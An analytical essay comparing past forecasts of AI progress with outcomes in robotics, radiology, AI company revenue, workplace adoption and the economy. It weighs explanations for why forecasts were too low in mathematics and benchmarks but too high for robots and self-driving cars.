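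Brooks says one reason for the difference is that acrobatic humanoids perform on hard, known surfaces, and their makers perfect each movement in advance by trial and error. A towel on the floor can make them fail. Handling objects rarely allows that kind of preparation, since a shirt, for example, lands in a different shape every time.

Since about 2024, robot makers have tried to solve this problem with the approach that worked for language. They train a large neural network on a broad mix of data, such as text, pictures, video and recordings of robots at work, then train it further on the particular job. In one common design, a vision-language-action model, the network receives camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of the robot's arms.

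Training one model on many tasks works better than building a separate system for each job. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks now starts from such a model. Tests by Anthropic support the same conclusion. General-purpose AI models handled objects far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model than when they controlled a robot arm directly, but on most tasks the vision-language-action model did slightly better without a supervisor.

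These methods have narrowed the gap between forecasts and results on laundry and tidying, which robots can now do in unfamiliar homes, but they have helped much less with precise work. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded about 52% of the time on average across a set of difficult chores, including unlocking a door with a key. Unlocking the door took the robot about five times as long as it takes a person. The robot also turned the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock.

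Robots still fail at household tasks about 88% of the time, according to a figure from Stanford's AI Index reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This overall rate is consistent with good results on laundry, one of the tasks robots do best.

It is unclear whether more training data would fix the rest. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) predicts that the speed of progress will depend partly on high-quality data. Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because their training mostly ignores the weight of objects and the forces involved in touching them. The robot turned the key without a force sensor, which is a small piece of evidence against Brooks. But robots have rarely shown that they can handle objects they have never touched before, as people do.

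### Films, factories and unsupervised work

A video of a robot doing a job is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maker chooses the objects, the room and which attempt to show. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that when humanoid makers demonstrated robots handling objects in person, a human operator was controlling the robot remotely. The makers' plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators. The examples below, all from Rivière and Denain, show how much the evidence varies.

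| Robot and job | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | One hour of uncut film | About 95% accuracy by the company's count, four times slower than a worker |
| Skild AI's robot, putting earphones in their case | Short film | At least three times slower than a person, with no other objects shown |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL, plugging in connectors | Factory use, described by the company | 99% reliability at human speed |
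| Amazon's Vulcan arm, picking and storing goods | Work in a real warehouse | Close to human speed, with a person called in for rare failures |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | Commercial work in warehouses | Apparently faster than people, once an employee has moved it into place |

Vulcan and Stretch, the two robots with the best evidence of useful work, aren't humanoids. Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area closed to people, and Stretch moves boxes from containers onto conveyor belts. Both do fairly simple jobs in places designed around them. CATL's humanoids are the most interesting exception, because they work with connectors that hang from flexible cables, which are very hard for robots to handle. If CATL's figures are right, a humanoid can match a person at one useful factory job, but the figures don't show that it could do a second job without more training.

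Speed matters less in practice than in the ESPAI laundry task. A robot that works 20 hours a day can take two and a half times as long over each item as a person on an eight-hour shift and still do as much. A household robot could fold clothes slowly while its owner is out. So robots may become useful at laundry before the researchers' forecast strictly comes true.

### Promises from robot makers

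Makers of humanoid robots have been much better at meeting demand than at finding work for the robots. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts worldwide production at more than 20,000 in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Real-world use rose by only 10%. Most of the robots went to uses such as research and collecting training data. An accurate forecast of production could therefore still be far off on real-world use.

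Even the number of robots is uncertain. The market research firm Berg Insight estimates that companies will ship 16,000 humanoids in 2026, according to I-Connect007. Interact Analysis gives a higher figure for the number built in 2025, so the two firms are probably counting different things.

One of the boldest promises comes from the head of a humanoid company, who said the robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks singles this out as implausible. There are about 130 million households, so the promise requires about 13 million robots. If every humanoid made anywhere from 2026 onwards went to an American home, production would have to grow about 3.4-fold every year:

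$$20{,}000 \times (3.4 + 3.4^2 + 3.4^3 + 3.4^4 + 3.4^5) \approx 13 \text{ million}$$

Production grew faster than that in 2025, but from a tiny base, and most buyers weren't households. Berg Insight expects shipments to grow by about 64% a year. At that rate, companies would ship roughly 300,000 humanoids worldwide from 2026 to 2030, about one-fortieth of the number needed to keep the promise. The deadline hasn't passed, but the promise will very probably fail.

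Other people in the industry are more cautious than its most confident executives. Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market* (2026) collects expert estimates of how long humanoids will take to sell on a large scale, which range from two years to a decade. The earliest comes from Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the robot maker ACE Robotics, who expects a tipping point by 2027. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025, in an article Brooks quotes, that many heads of humanoid companies thought people expected too much of their robots. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

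Sceptics have also made errors. The yearly State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find uses for them. But investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. The forecasters may have been right that uses would be hard to find, but investors put money in before anyone found them.

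### Brooks on hands and homes

Brooks's 2018 predictions about robots have held up well so far, though few of the dates have arrived.

| Prediction | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Not due |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration by January 2026 |
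| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Not due |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No demonstration by January 2026 |

He was right about both demonstrations by his usual rule for "no earlier than" dates. But he had hoped to see a parcel robot in a laboratory by now, and he no longer expects one in use this decade. He writes that widely used robot hands have not improved in 40 years, apart from suction grippers, which have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile.

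Brooks's verdict on home robots depends on whether they can handle steps. Physical Intelligence's robots can tidy homes they haven't seen before, which is a large part of what a household robot needs to do, but Brooks knew of no suitable home robot that could manage a cluttered house with even one step. He excludes small four-legged robots, which can climb but aren't safe around children and can't do chores.

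In March 2025, Brooks made a new prediction about humanoids for the decade to the end of 2035. He wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He added that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous for people to be near unless someone invented new kinds of mechanical systems. The danger from falls rises roughly with the cube of the robot's weight. A light robot is safer but can't carry much or hold up an elderly person.

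This prediction is much harder to check than the ones from 2018. Brooks says robot hands may improve markedly by 2036 and still be "pathetic", so nobody can say how good they would have to be to prove him wrong. The part about safety has an exception for new mechanical designs, which he could use to discount almost any success. He knows the subject unusually well, because he has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. But his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

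### Forecasts for the next few years

The LEAP panel answered questions about robotics in a recent survey round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are a poor guide to progress in robotics, because its definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. AGI could arrive by that definition while robots are still slow at physical tasks such as folding shirts.

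LEAP has also asked its panel about broad scenarios for AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow-progress scenario was too fast to serve as a baseline. It cites one of the more optimistic Wall Street analysts, who expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, longer than the slow scenario implied. If the objection is right, the probability panellists assigned to the slow scenario doesn't show how slowly they expected robots to improve.

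Forecasters on Metaculus are more confident. In mid-2026 they gave a 74% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost about $20,000. Many robots already cost less than that, so the forecast mostly depends on what counts as learning a new task. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* says humanoids are still experimental, slow and expensive to run. Another points out that replacing seven million workers would take a great many robots, however capable they were.

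## Medicine, business and the economy

People often summarize the record by saying that AI's abilities arrive earlier than expected but its effects later. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version, which Epoch AI quotes, models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Radiology fits this fairly well. AI companies' revenue doesn't, because it has grown faster than nearly every forecast. Output and employment have changed about as little as most forecasters expected.

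### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists "in five years", then adding that "it might be ten years", and both deadlines have now passed.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton knew a great deal about whether AI would learn to read scans but much less about whether hospitals would still need radiologists, which also depends on the rest of the job, the law and the demand for scans. Gans found the argument compelling at the time, and neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

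On narrow questions, AI beat even the five-year deadline. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. If that counts as doing better than radiologists, the pace ratio is about 5. But most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image. US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, and about 60% of these deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, three conditions that account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

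Diagnosing whatever appears on a scan is much harder. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared five general-purpose models with radiologists on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months Gemini 3 Pro reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

A second version of the test followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the strongest models nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. The main score also takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored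 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less.

For radiology as a whole, the five-year forecast was far too optimistic, but the ten-year one may have been close. If a model first matches radiologists on this kind of test in 2027, the pace ratios will be about 0.45 for the five-year forecast and 0.9 for the ten-year one. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put his error at about a factor of three, which would move the five-year date to around 2031.

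The best evidence from everyday practice comes from breast screening. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme, compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading of each scan by two people. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that readers in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this establishes only that AI support was no worse than the usual system.

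That is a large saving of labour on one routine task, but people still read the scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds no evidence that AI could replace the radiologist, and reports that accuracy varies widely between studies. The review measures accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The average is about 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73, which is mediocre, to 0.96.

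Hinton's advice has turned out much worse than his prediction. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number of practising US radiologists rose about 12% to 38,306 between 2010 and 2022. The American College of Radiology cites a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 and that employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. The country had 5,630 radiologists in training in 2024, and would have had none if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice.

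The number of radiologists has grown, but without AI, hospitals might have wanted even more of them. Relative to population, the number barely rose, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people, while an ageing population needed more scans. Radiologists also do more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading them. One reader objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans, so they may be more exposed to automation than the radiologists in that study.

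### Company revenue

Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it rises faster than the yearly total when a company is growing. These are the main forecasts of it:

| Forecaster | Companies and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
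| *AI 2027* | Leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not due |

The AI Digest respondents, who mostly expected rapid progress, were too low by almost half. Part of the blame lies with the survey, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast amounted to growth of 3.4 times from the outdated figure. The same growth from the right one would have given

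$$6.4 \times \frac{16}{4.7} \approx 21.8 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Epoch AI makes a slightly different correction. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to keep growing two to three times a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. On these two estimates, the outdated figure explains about a fifth to two-fifths of the miss. The rest is forecasting error, because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, faster than those respondents assumed.

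Respondents might also have mistakenly forecast the year's total revenue, which would have been lower than annualised revenue. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly used annualised revenue and two clearly used the yearly total. The other 22 were too vague to classify. This confusion probably explains little, since the survey quoted annualised figures.

Progress has been slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted on most measures, but revenue has been higher. The AI Futures Project found only a small difference in revenue at the end of 2025. By September 2026, according to Todd, the highest-earning company was making about 1.7 times what the scenario had predicted. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 is the most likely in the table to prove too high. Todd thinks it may have been over-optimistic, though the result could still fall within the stated range.

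### AI at work

Forecasters also expected too little use of AI at work. The typical LEAP forecast was that AI would be used for about 4% of work at the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. The panel's founding paper had put the share at the time at a little over 4%, so the forecast allowed for almost no growth. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 requires the share to roughly double, which Todd considers possible.

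Asking a chatbot to tidy up an email is enough to count as "assisted". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, estimated in July 2026 that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Most had not yet used it on any scale. Some had become less productive because they had hired people to find uses for AI and had so far gained little from it.

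### Output and employment

Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They were right, though that forecast is easy to get right over a year or two.

AI has raised US output a little, mainly because companies are spending money to build it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

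The rise in share prices that accompanied data-centre construction also raised output, because people with more wealth spend more. Furman finds that this effect was larger than that of the construction itself. Together the two had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, with data centres alone accounting for only about 0.1 points of the fall in unemployment. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model. Even so, the AI boom has probably created more jobs in the US so far than AI has destroyed.

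None of this includes the work that AI does for its users. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. US labour productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% in all, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth.

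Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic reading of the same figures, which is that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from earlier investment in AI. Carollo and colleagues dispute that cause, finding that the pickup mostly began before firms were using generative AI. The economist Ilian Mihov told the same Chinese news outlet as Furman that productivity growth had slowed again in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting take-off. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's effect on output.

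The employment figures can also make AI's effect look larger than it is. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said in February that the US had created almost no jobs over the previous year. But the labour force had hardly grown either, and unemployment was close to its normal long-run level. By November, Furman described the economy as being at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but they judge the overall effects on the labour market to be small and mixed.

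### What company leaders and *AI 2027* expected

Company leaders have predicted much larger effects on jobs. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The warning can't be proven wrong before 2030, and the word "could" means it may never be clearly wrong. But for it to come true, the effects on young workers would have to grow enormously in the next three and a half years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has since emphasized more the ways AI might change and expand work.

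OpenAI's Sam Altman has moved further, from years of predicting rapid job losses to recently suggesting that AI may have created more jobs than it has removed. The Decoder notes that research doesn't yet support either claim. Furman's estimate gives some support to the claim that AI has created more jobs, but the jobs he counts come from building data centres and from the stock market, and could disappear if the boom ended.

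*AI 2027* made a more specific forecast about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It predicted that in 2025 they would "function more like employees", taking instructions through office chat programs and making large changes to code. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast "fairly accurate". Its main evidence was that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at an annual rate of more than $500 million by September 2025. That revenue shows that programmers found the agent worth paying for, but not that it worked like an employee. The group also found no especially heavy use through chat programs.

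The same scenario predicted that agents for everyday errands, such as ordering food, would struggle to find users in 2025, and they did. So it correctly predicted that programmers would adopt agents well before everyone else did.

### Public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. The share had been about 0.4% in 2024, so respondents expected it to grow about fivefold, but it grew by roughly 50%. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the share above 5%.

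This overshoot is not very informative. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. In a poll of 1,000 people, the rise from 0.4% to 0.6% is two people. The question also doesn't count people who worry about AI but worry more about prices or crime.

### Whether effects come late

A forecaster could have been badly wrong about AI companies' revenue and still right about GDP, because the companies started so small that their revenue could grow fast without changing the economy much. At the end of 2024, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about 0.02% of US GDP, which is about $34 trillion a year by Furman's figures. The $100 billion they were earning by July 2026 is about 0.3%, and some of it came from customers abroad.

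Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may differ from what they gain. An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms is an example. Medicare, the US public insurer, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But Mousa reports that a study of seven clinics that had adopted it found they were doing 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

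"Abilities early, effects late" is therefore too simple, because two of the effects, sales of AI and its use at work, grew faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters were about right on output and employment. The phrase best describes bold predictions about whole professions, such as Hinton's. In those cases, AI learned parts of the job within a year or two, but the number of people doing it kept rising.

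## Why the errors run in different directions

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics and on written tests, and overestimated it in self-driving cars and household robots. They could have allowed for AI being better at some things than others, so explaining their errors also requires identifying what they missed. The five main candidates are the kind of task, whether the forecast was about an ability or its use, who made the forecast, the arithmetic of test scores, and a speed-up in progress since 2024.

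### The kind of task

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to get computers to rival adults at board games and intelligence tests than to give them a toddler's ability to see and move. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these abilities, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Anyone who judges a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes a person will expect machines to fold laundry before they prove theorems.

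A second reason is that AI systems can practise some tasks more easily than others. If a computer can check an answer in seconds, a model can try a problem repeatedly and learn from the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on in this way. A self-driving car can't practise like that on the situations that matter most, because even a large fleet rarely meets them and failing in one could kill somebody. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death only about once every 4.7 million miles.

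METR used existing data to estimate how fast time horizons were growing in different fields. In contest mathematics they doubled about every three months. For Tesla's driving software, the time the car drove before a person had to take over doubled about every 20 months. Over a year, mathematics grew roughly 16-fold and driving 1.5-fold. The Tesla figure is rough because it relies on reports from owners, who may use the software only where they trust it. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. But these problems don't easily explain such a large gap.

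If the amount of practice available explains the errors, tasks that limit practice should take AI longer than forecast, even when they are done entirely on a computer. The games in the 2016 survey fit this well. Programs with the equivalent of decades of practice beat the human reference scores on Atari games years earlier than forecast, while the task that allowed only 20 minutes of play took longer than forecast.

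Moravec's observation covers only how hard a task is for machines now, and a forecast also depends on how fast they are improving. In early 2025, time horizons for using a computer through its screen were about 50 times shorter than those for mathematics or code. In one sample of failures, more than three-quarters involved clicking in the wrong place, a mistake few people would make. Yet the computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others, roughly two years behind. This may partly explain why AI Digest respondents underestimated the OSWorld score.

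This pattern has exceptions in both directions. Chess is digital and easy to score, but the 1957 forecast was 30 years too early, partly because nobody yet had a method that could turn practice into skill. And some physical technology spreads very fast. SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times in its first eight years and more than 500 times in the next eight, growth that Brooks says he did not foresee.

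### An ability or its use

A system can set a record score by doing well under test conditions, but widespread use requires it to work nearly every time, and someone has to permit it and pay for it. Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at different speeds, and that many people go wrong by assuming they move at the same speed. If so, forecasts should tend to predict new abilities too late and widespread use too early, even within one field.

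The gap between doing a task sometimes and doing it reliably is larger than most people would guess. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% time horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On the standard curve, that ratio fixes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so we can work out the horizon for 99% success:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5} \approx 0.86 \qquad \frac{h_{50}}{h_{99}} = 99^{1/\beta} \approx 207$$

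A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. The last figure is only a rough extrapolation, because it assumes the curve holds far from the point where METR's measurements are most reliable. But it shows how a model can beat every forecast of its time horizon and still be too unreliable to use unsupervised on a job where mistakes have serious consequences.

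Test conditions also flatter the models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks.

Radiology fits this explanation well: a model beat radiologists at one narrow task within about a year of Hinton's forecast, and hospitals still employ more radiologists than they did then. Revenue and the use of AI at work don't fit, since both grew faster than forecasters expected. The reason may be that use comes late mainly where mistakes do serious damage or are hard to catch. A programmer can run the code, and an office worker can reread an email before sending it, so both can use a tool that often fails. A passenger in a driverless car can't check the car's decisions before it acts on them.

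The difference between ability and use is also hard to separate from the kind of task. Nearly all the mathematics forecasts were about what AI could do, while most of the self-driving forecasts were about cars that people could buy or hail. The 2016 survey helps separate the two because its respondents forecast when each task, physical or digital, would be feasible. The errors still ran both ways, with text and coding tasks achieved earlier than forecast and robotics tasks later, so the difference between ability and use can't fully explain them.

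### Who made the forecast

The worst self-driving misses came from companies with cars to sell, and the worst mathematics misses from panels with nothing to gain from optimism. Perhaps cars came late and proofs came early only because salespeople forecast the cars and cautious people forecast the proofs. If so, each group should make the same kind of error in every field. Several groups made forecasts in more than one:

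| Forecasters | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Writing text and code | Robots in a 5 km race | Laundry, Angry Birds |
| Contestants, 2021 | Competition mathematics, exam questions | Recognising actions in videos | Altered pictures, slightly |
| XPT participants, 2022 | Four AI benchmarks | | Hydrogen, carbon capture |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Hacking tests, revenue | FrontierMath, machine-learning problems | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |

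Every group erred in both directions, so general optimism or caution can't explain the direction of the errors. The XPT is the most striking case, but the Forecasting Research Institute compared test scores in AI with costs and tonnages in climate technology. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the difference between what a technology can do and how it is used as to the difference between fields.

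Optimists also underestimated some of the things they worried about most. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Yet when OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, the respondents' median forecast had put the chance of that at only 30%. According to Epoch AI, many of them had doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons.

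A forecaster's outlook still matters, because someone who expects rapid progress will do well in fast-moving domains and badly in slow ones. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, though they were no more accurate overall. In mathematics, similar optimism served some company leaders well. Demis Hassabis, for example, came very close in predicting when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem.

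The choice of forecaster matters most for self-driving cars. In 2016 the median AI researcher expected machines to drive trucks by 2027, and in 2018 Brooks gave dates for robotaxis that have mostly held up. Unlike the carmakers' forecasts, neither has proved far too optimistic so far.

### The arithmetic of test scores

Some errors come from treating a percentage as if it rose in a straight line. A score can't go above 100%, so analysts usually assume that it follows an S-shaped logistic curve as ability improves:

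$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $x$, called the log-odds, is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. If ability improves steadily, $x$ rises by equal steps but $p$ does not. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of

$$\ln\frac{0.04}{0.96} - \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.71$$

The same step along the curve takes a score from 30% to 47%, or from 80% to 89%. Starting at 2% and repeating the step gives 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60%, 75%, 86% and 93%. A forecaster who extended the first rise, from 2% to 4%, in a straight line would predict 16% at the point where the score reaches 75%, which is far too low. One who extended the rise from 60% to 75% would predict 90% and then more than 100%, which is too high, because the curve gives 86% and 93%.

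On FrontierMath, the record score rose by 39 points in the year to the end of 2025 and by another 53 in the next nine months, which looks like a sharp acceleration. In log-odds, it rose by 3.5 and then by 3.1, so the yearly rate increased only from about 3.5 to 4.2. Todd says he made this mistake in early 2025, had corrected it by the end of that year, and forecast more accurately afterwards.

The curve may also explain part of the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that some respondents argued the record, at about 72%, was on the "steep part of the s-curve", but a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The record had just risen from 55% to 71.7%. Another rise of the same number of points would have taken it to 88%, the median forecast, while an equal rise in log-odds would have taken it to 84%. The actual result was 80.9%. The difference between the two projections would account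 for about four of the seven points by which the median forecast missed, though we don't know how many respondents reasoned this way.

Equal steps in log-odds aren't necessarily equal steps in ability, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the logistic curve is a convention, and that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. More importantly, this explanation applies only to percentages. Forecasters also underestimated time horizons and revenue, which have no ceiling.

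### Faster progress since 2024

If progress sped up after most people had made their forecasts, those forecasts would all be too low. The main evidence for a speed-up comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In METR's data, time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

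The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which get much more reinforcement learning during training and work through a problem at length before answering. According to a later update from Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checks how well each predicts the following months, then moves the date forward and repeats. On three of four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

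The three measures that sped up depend mostly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. The speed-up may therefore also be partly due to the kind of task.

The most serious challenge is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Steady improvement would then look like a speed-up once models reached the newer tests. METR's tasks have a similar join. About a quarter are single short actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that need many actions in a row. For a job of 20 actions, raising the success rate on each one from 95% to 98% changes the result a great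 deal:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

A three-point gain on METR's short tasks corresponds to a 31-point gain on its long ones. Scores began rising faster around when models had mastered the short tasks. WeirdML, which doesn't join short and long tasks in this way, shows no speed-up. The essay calls its similar argument about Epoch AI's index "far from conclusive".

Nguyen and Fithian refitted the curve to allow for stretches where longer tasks are barely harder, and the resulting estimates of the models' ability still follow METR's trend almost exactly. But they used the same tasks, so their result can't rule out an effect of the join.

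Even if the challenge is right, it does little to vindicate the forecasts. People were forecasting these scores and time horizons, so anyone who extended the old trend would have guessed too low whether AI progress had sped up or the tests had changed. Some evidence of faster progress also comes from outside the tests. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, and in 2026 the best-known open problems in mathematics began to be solved at an unprecedented rate.

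Others expected the fast growth to end soon. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its turning point in June 2025. They offered the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast. Their curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which is a few hours. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and by November 2026 the best public model had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. The S-curve fitted the past data more closely than an exponential did, but that was poor evidence about future growth.

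*METR Time Horizons* gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown: companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small share of their computing. That argument could still prove right in 2027.

The large errors on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023 came before the speed-up, so it can't explain them. It also can't fully explain why forecasts from spring 2026 were still too low, since anyone could see the faster trend by then. Some forecasters had reason not to trust the faster trend at first. METR's original report suggested that horizons might be doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. It was therefore sensible to hedge between the old trend and the new one, as Todd did, even though his forecast turned out too low.

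### How much each explains

The kind of task explains most of the pattern. In the 2016 survey, researchers forecast physical and digital tasks at the same time and under the same definition of success, yet their errors still ran in different directions. METR's comparison of mathematics and driving, which doesn't depend on forecasts, also shows a large difference in the speed of progress. The evidence is weakest for robotics, because the survey included only three robotics tasks and AI achieved one of them on time.

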